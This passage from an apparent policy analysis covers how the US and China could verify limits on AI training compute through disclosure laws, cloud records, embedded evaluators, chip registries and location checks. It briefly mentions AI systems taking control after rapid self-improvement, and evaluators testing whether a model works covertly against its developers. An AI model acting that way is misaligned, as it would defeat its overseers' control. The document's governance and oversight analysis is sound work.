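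Both orders need a register of chips and working verification tools, so a government can start on these before it chooses an order. Having the tools early would make building up safer and a stop shorter. If a crisis came before the tools were ready, a government with a good register could at least tell inspectors which buildings to switch off.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have chosen neither order. At their September summit they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the US text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The quoted terms do not limit training.

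Even the incident channel needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. These steps would form a small phased regime that, like Belfield's, begins with domestic reporting.

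On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Harack and colleagues consider such knowledge sharing feasible with today's tools. It doesn't require either country to prove how it uses its chips.

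The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two countries would negotiate them. They could become the first phase of something larger, or they could just restate the agreement on military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

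Unofficial talks have gone on for much longer. CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The discussions have produced research reports and work on shared terminology, which negotiators would need to define a training run.

### The officials' case against limits

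Trump's talk of guardrails departed from his usual position. He has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for that reason. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, telling CNBC that American companies must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were already using, The Straits Times reported.

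This argument is strong against a limit that only the United States observes. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The argument is weaker against a limit that binds both countries, since China would have to stop as well, but it still has some force because Washington can't yet verify what Chinese data centres compute. An official who distrusts Beijing has good reason to reject a training cap today and to fund the verification tools that might make one acceptable later. IFP recommends tighter controls on chip sales to China and joint work with China on verification, and regards the American lead as a source of time and bargaining power.

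Better verification tools wouldn't settle what each side gets out of an agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If an agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support.

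Chip policy is changing what a first phase could offer. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he concedes China would then make its own. Belfield's plan relies on access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. That reward is still worth something if, as Bessent says, Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. As they catch up, the reward will lose its value, and the United States will depend more on China's permission to inspect the factories that make new chips.

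## Starting with company disclosures and cloud records

The US and Chinese governments don't need a treaty to find out what their own companies are training. Each can order developers to report their training runs and ask the companies that rent out chips who used them and for how long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the amount and allocation of compute verifiable today or in the near future. But most of the evidence would come from the companies themselves, so its value depends on who checks it.

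### What the law already requires

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in late November 2026 | What the authority learns about a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | That the model passed the threshold, and its compute and training time on request |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, risk summaries and incidents, but no compute total |
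| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Training plans, security and test results, plus the place and size of large clusters |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare large training runs. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain, Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a company that planned such a run shortly before starting it could finish before it had to notify the Commission.

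California uses compute mainly to decide which developers its law covers. Developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They don't have to disclose how much compute they used to train a model or where they trained it. New York's law is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI.

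Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 American executive order instructed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from developers of large models and from anyone who acquired a large computing cluster, including the cluster's location and total computing power. The cluster reports were more useful for verification because they would have provided a first list of sites to check. The European, Californian and New York laws don't require such a list.

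*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that such laws should be based on a system's training data and intended use instead of its compute. Whatever its merits for consumer protection, this approach would leave a verifier with no run size to check. A more practical difficulty is that existing duties cover little. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls for the public and government to see more of how AI companies automate their research. It finds that companies disclose most of the relevant information voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all.

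### Reporting where the compute goes

Dean and Larsen propose shifting compute away from capabilities research. Their proposal depends on a reporting scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which could start before any limit takes effect.

The company first logs every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry records the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also identifies the code and datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. These links should help an auditor reconstruct a large project that consists of thousands of small jobs. For a customer's job, the entry records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used in training. The company also keeps the text of the exchange, unless an agreement with the customer forbids it.

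Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

The company then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classed as non-capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest a sample of 30, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

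The random sample would probably catch substantial mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in this category really went to capabilities work, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the share were a twentieth, the chance would be 21 per cent in one report and about 5 per cent over two. But a draw reveals mislabelling only if the job's description is honest enough for a reader to recognise the work, and the sample covers only jobs in the log.

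Dean and Larsen's example shows a company before and after it reallocates its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to other research.

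Suppose the company has a million H100-equivalents, which provide 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks. Capabilities work uses 222 million of these before the change and 67 million after it. At 40 per cent utilisation, 67 million GPU-hours come to about 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company could comply fully and still complete a run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP every two weeks. The scheme would slow research across the company, but it wouldn't stop large runs, and Dean and Larsen don't claim that it would. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They expect a year's delay to be too little to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

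Just delaying the large runs would be easier to check, but Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay. The next approved run could then bring a sudden jump in capability, and China might steal the methods in the meantime.

### How far could an auditor trust the figures?

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. They worry most that a company under pressure to report a low number may drift, without anyone having to lie, towards using outside compute that isn't in its records or classifying capabilities work as something else.

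Dean and Larsen first propose a legal remedy. Companies would state explicitly that they do neither, and would include this disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. California already forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with such a framework. Later, the disclosure would move into financial reports or come under a dedicated law with heavier penalties. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully once they are liable for them.

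The second remedy is stronger auditing, which they argue could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure. They reached this estimate by argument, in a proposal that they published quickly and whose details they are not very confident about, so it would be unwise to treat it as a measured error.

Even so, if an error of that size let 6 per cent of a million H100-equivalents escape the audit, the company would have 60,000 of them for undisclosed work. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days and 10²⁴ in less than 12 hours. The error would be tolerable for an auditor checking whether capabilities research takes up 20 or 66 per cent of a company's compute, but far too large for enforcing the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the MIRI draft treaty.

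Lifland distinguishes between showing that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split and showing that there is no other compute. The auditor has to do both. Company logs can help show the split, but ruling out other compute takes evidence from outside the logs, such as purchase records, leases and power bills. Physical measurements could later test whether the logged jobs match what the chips did.

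The claimed split also depends on what the company counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to work even if companies relabel their work. They would rather class harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research through, and they ignore activities that use little compute. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and harder to game, but they decided against it because companies should be able to use the remaining compute for safety research, and because public access to models spreads information about what those models can do. If reviewers can't agree on the edge cases, Westover and Sheffield would fall back on a broader definition that also counts narrow safety work and narrow product development. I think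 each exemption makes the rule more attractive to companies but gives the auditor another boundary to check.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns them keeps records for its own purposes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to add "know your customer" checks like those in banking. A provider would verify a large customer's identity before renting out the chips, and report to the government when the customer's use passed a threshold.

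A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, but not always whom that customer is acting for. It knows how many chips the customer rented, which type, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them. Contracts, privacy rules and encryption usually prevent it from seeing the customer's code, data or model, so it can't directly check the number of parameters or tokens and may not know whether a job is training or inference.

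Billing records are most useful for ruling customers out. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the chips running at their full 16-bit peak. At the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, the total would be 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, so a regulator can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer crossed the EU's threshold. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for the same period could not have crossed it, even using 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed. The regulator can rule out such customers and question only the few who remain.

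The US Commerce Department has just made customer checks a condition of some chip exports. Under its rule of 16 November, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule takes into account a customer's ultimate parent company and treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences.

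The rule is meant to deny China compute, but the same questions would produce records that a verifier could use. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s take 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵. The limit would therefore work much better as a tripwire for a threshold of 10²⁵ than for one of 10²⁴. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute remotely, and about a third of the compute it can use for the most advanced models. It also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which doesn't currently cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

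### A few large companies, and what lies outside them

A government that wants to know about the largest training runs can begin with a handful of developers and the cloud companies that supply them. These companies all employ accountants and lawyers, and they have a lot to lose. Any inventory of their compute will go out of date quickly, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, so a perfect count from 2024 would have covered less than a quarter of what the company had a year later.

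OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For now, a government therefore needs reports from the owners of the other chips as well as disclosures from these five developers. The five developers' share may grow much larger within a few years, which would make their disclosures more informative.

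Cloud records don't help when a developer owns its chips, as Google does, because there is no outside invoice to compare with the developer's log. The regulator has to use chip purchases, construction records and electricity contracts instead.

Customers who spread their work over several providers cause a different problem, because each provider sees only its own part. Ten bills for 1,000 H100s each could belong to ten small customers or to one large one. Providers would have to report to a common register that groups customers by their ultimate owner. They could also look for signs that jobs at different sites are parts of the same workload, which is probably feasible with data large providers can collect.

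Foreign cloud providers may have no duty to answer requests for records. Export rules give the US government some influence over providers that need American chips, but much less over a Chinese cloud company that runs Chinese chips in China. A rival government would depend on the Chinese government to collect that company's records and hand them over.

Some providers also own part of their customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. They profit when those customers' models succeed, so a regulator shouldn't treat their records as independent confirmation. Commercial ties also make it unclear which company should report some of the compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to some developers' models through their clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move the compute behind those sales to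 research. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Unless the rules assign this compute to either the provider or the developer, both might report it, or neither might.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access like an employee's. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

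The arguments since then have mostly been about control. As recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions.

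Money is the other point of dispute. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

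Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A compute auditor would also need employees who are willing to talk, because the people most likely to know about an unlogged cluster are the staff who run it.

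OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups can receive saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

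These first assessments focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether training encouraged a model to work covertly against its developers. A compute auditor would use some of the same access for the more routine task of matching job logs to chips, leases and electricity bills. This may be easier, since evaluators admit that their tests often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. Compute audits would also have to continue for as long as the rule did. Apollo's team is due to leave after four months, while Dean and Larsen's scheme would produce a new disclosure to check every two weeks.

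## Counting chips and tracking where they go

An auditor who reads a company's job logs still needs to know how many chips the company has. Production and sales records can provide an independent count, because every AI chip starts in one of a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips, and one training run can span several. A missing chip is hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer.

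### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip begins in a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield. Finally, companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers for cloud companies and other buyers.

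A verifier could keep a record at each stage and compare it with the next:

| Stage | Who controls it | What to record | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Each EUV machine, its owner and its site | Export officials, with ASML's service records |
| Logic | Mainly TSMC | Wafers processed and working chips cut from them | Inspectors in the factory |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each customer | Inspectors and national regulators |
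| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Serial number of each finished chip, and failed units | Inspectors in the plant |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Which chips went into which server | Auditors with the packaging records |
| Sale | Chip designers and distributors | Buyer, ultimate owner and destination | Customs and export officials |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and other owners | Building, rack and installation date | Inspectors who count the chips |

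Suppose the memory makers shipped enough stacks for a million chips of one model, and the packaging plant registered only 900,000. An inspector would ask where the other stacks went. Spoiled parts and spare stock would explain some of the difference, so a small diversion could still go unnoticed.

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the leading chips, few enough for inspectors to watch them all. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. Chipmaking machines also need maintenance, which gives governments some influence after the sale. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a bill called the Match Act would require companies such as ASML to get American permission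 before servicing restricted machines in China.

Tracking gets harder after packaging, when chips pass from a few factories to many assemblers, distributors and buyers. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million of these were in operation and about four million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A list of working data centres would have missed those four million.

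### How China's own chips change the picture

The US government can order Nvidia to hand over its sales records, but it can't do the same with Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by the end of 2025, at least by rated speed. Total Chinese production is still small. The Hudson Institute cites IFP estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips (a much faster successor to the H100) in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

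Producing 1 or 2 per cent of the American total leaves China far behind in a race, but that output would be more than enough to break a strict rule. Even if the chips were only as fast as an H100, 62,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours.

The upper estimate is more than two and a half times the lower one, which suggests that outsiders can count only roughly without access. For a more precise count, foreign inspectors would need to enter the Chinese factories that make the chips' logic and memory. Memory may be the best place to start, since a shortage of it probably limits how many chips China can finish. If Beijing refused, a verifier could still compare China's declarations with outside estimates, but might miss a discrepancy of tens of thousands of chips.

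### A registry and a physical count

A chip registry is a list of who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart think the parties could set one up in less than a year. Owners would enter the chips they hold, ideally by serial number and model, and update the entry whenever they sold or moved one. Inspectors would then visit each declared site, choose serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips.

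A random sample works well for detecting missing chips if a substantial share is missing. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are gone. A sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of the missing chips. If only 10 are gone, the chance rises to 74 per cent.

The required sample depends on the share of chips missing rather than the size of the site, so the same number of missing chips is harder to detect at a larger site. If 1,000 chips are missing from a site with a million, inspectors have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Those 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so for a low threshold inspectors would need much larger samples or a full count.

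Inspectors should also read the serial number electronically from a working chip, because a printed label is weak evidence. They could visit two sites on the same day, or leave seals and cameras behind, to stop an owner from presenting the same chip at both. A seal would show that someone had opened the server, though it wouldn't prevent them from removing a chip. Scher and Thiergart would add perimeter controls, and they cite nuclear weapons treaties as precedent for such shared monitoring.

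Owners also resell chips and discard worn-out ones. In a resale, the buyer and seller could both report the transfer, and the seller would remain responsible for the chip until an inspector had seen it at its new address. Disposal is riskier, since a chip reported as scrap might be repaired instead. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

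The registry has to record deliveries, because an export licence only permits a sale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped as of that month, so a registry compiled from the licences would have wrongly placed all of them in China.

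### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Between inspections, a chip could help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

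maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a verifier's signal arrives after one millisecond, the signal and reply have covered at most 300 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the maximum distance to about 100 kilometres, but a cautious verifier would use the higher figure in case part of the route was a radio link.

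Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier suspects they have gone to Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou couldn't reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 17 milliseconds. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, which rules out China. But the reply doesn't show which building the chip is in, or even that it is still in Malaysia. A slow reply is inconclusive, because network congestion can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be.

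The method also fails if someone extracts the private key, since another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place. The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state with physical access to them. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop, and then more than another year to make up a large share of the world's stock.

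A quicker option is to put an existing chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. The processor could later perform other checks, but someone has to find the chip before fitting the processor. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond, so the rules would also have to specify how long a chip may go without responding before an inspector visits.

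### American legislation and Nvidia's software

Congress has been moving towards location checks for exported chips since 2025, though the proposed requirements have become looser. The original Chip Security Act would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously passed a lighter version. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version didn't force companies to install tracking technology and let existing business security practices count as a chip security mechanism.

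The bill is now likely to become part of the annual defence act. Eastland reports that the last of the lawmakers who had to approve it did so on 3 December, but Congress has not yet passed the act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A verifier would learn much less from an owner's inventory report than from a signed reply timed by a trusted server.

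Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for American government audits. That could help catch smuggling by a Malaysian or Singaporean customer, but the requirement doesn't cover chips inside the United States or Huawei's chips. China would also have little reason to trust a report from an American company's software.

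### How many chips already sold are untraced?

Chips already in use are harder to track because no registry recorded their sale. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 can be traced to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese companies and 3.36 million have other owners. These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips.

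Epoch AI infers the chips' owners from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' investment spending, and doesn't trace individual chips. It also doesn't know which country most of them are in. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category. A verifier looking for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need figures a hundred times more precise.

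The data are still useful for deciding whom to ask first. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The "Other" owners include neoclouds, national laboratories and businesses that run their own servers, and most of them have no reason to hide. Many would probably register as soon as the law required it.

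The total also keeps growing. Epoch AI reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's processors in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a tenth of the world's stock nine months earlier.

Smugglers have a reason to hide their chips. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so the lower end of the range is well supported and the upper end is much less certain. Estimates have risen since CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found listings on three Chinese online marketplaces that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called those data patchy and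 likely unreliable.

Mismatched customs records can also show investigators which trade routes to examine, though they can't identify individual shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Some recent cases involve companies well known to the chip makers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. One of the accused is a co-founder of Supermicro. In November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, on its list of restricted buyers after allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.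 Even with an accurate record of the first sale, a verifier therefore has to check that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

### How large a cluster could they form?

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach three thresholds at 40 per cent utilisation:

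| Chips in one cluster (H100-equivalents) | What the number represents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | All chips without a named owner | 9 minutes | 15 hours | 6 days |
| 1 million | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 660,000 | Median estimate of smuggled chips | 1 hour | 4 days | 44 days |

The untraced chips are unlikely to be at a single site. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the untraced chips belong to many owners with no common plan. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s is much more plausible, and it could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in only three days.

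The same arithmetic shows how complete a registry must be to ensure that no hidden cluster can reach the cap within a year. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden cluster must have fewer than about 79,000 H100s, or 0.4 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it must have fewer than 80. The 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A's forecasters expect to be missed would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents in a stock this size, which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months.

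### Finding the owners

Scher and colleagues propose a search that starts with the largest clusters, since these could be used to break the rule fastest and are the easiest to find. Owners of clusters above the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to report them immediately. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and foreign inspectors could check a sample of these records. Even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

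Smaller clusters require different methods. Governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored facility. They could also watch the repair trade and pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Sting operations are practical only at home, because no government would want another's undercover agents on its territory. Whistleblowers can help both domestic and foreign verifiers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their evidence on illegal exports.

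The plan sets deadlines for bringing clusters under monitoring. On the MIRI group's faster assumptions about chip speed, they compare with the time to threshold as follows:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

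Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in a size band could finish a forbidden run, so larger clusters in the same band have much more time than they need. One with 900 chips, for example, could finish in 13 days but might not be monitored until day 100. The schedule is therefore safe only if officials already know where most of these clusters are. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect.

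### Would a registry amount to surveillance?

When AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics said its chip controls would create an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates some medicines in much the same way, and few people would call the result a police state. Factories that make Xanax or Adderall register with the government and accept inspections. So do pharmacies, which also record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients face paperwork and occasional shortages, but Xanax still costs only about $14 a month.

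Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate, because fewer and larger companies make them. He expects prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't cover laptops and phones. He concedes that chip companies, which now face average regulation, would become some of the most heavily regulated in the country, that Plan A would ban training new models that anyone can download, and that a boom in consumer electronics might require a tax on ordinary devices.

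The comparison with the medicine database is convincing for a registry of large chip owners, which would be less intrusive in one respect because it would list companies rather than patients. But Plan A would also let either Washington or Beijing halt the chips remotely, and pharmacies face no such control. The lower MIRI limit of 16 H100s would also cover university laboratories and small companies.

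The critics have a stronger case against searching for chips already sold. Undercover purchases, interviews with technicians and paid informants resemble policing illegal drugs more than inspecting pharmacies, and Alexander himself lists police raids among the harms of drug prohibition. A government could limit such policing by offering to buy unregistered chips at a generous price before it starts investigating people.

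Foreign governments object on different grounds, namely sovereignty and data security. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese academic analysis from Fudan University, argues that American location checks and inspections abroad would threaten both in the host country and turn its data centres into something like an American "enclave". Under the current American proposals, other countries would supply location data to the United States. A registry that both the United States and China could read would answer part of this objection, but each government would have to show the other where it keeps its most valuable computers.

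## Searching for undeclared data centres

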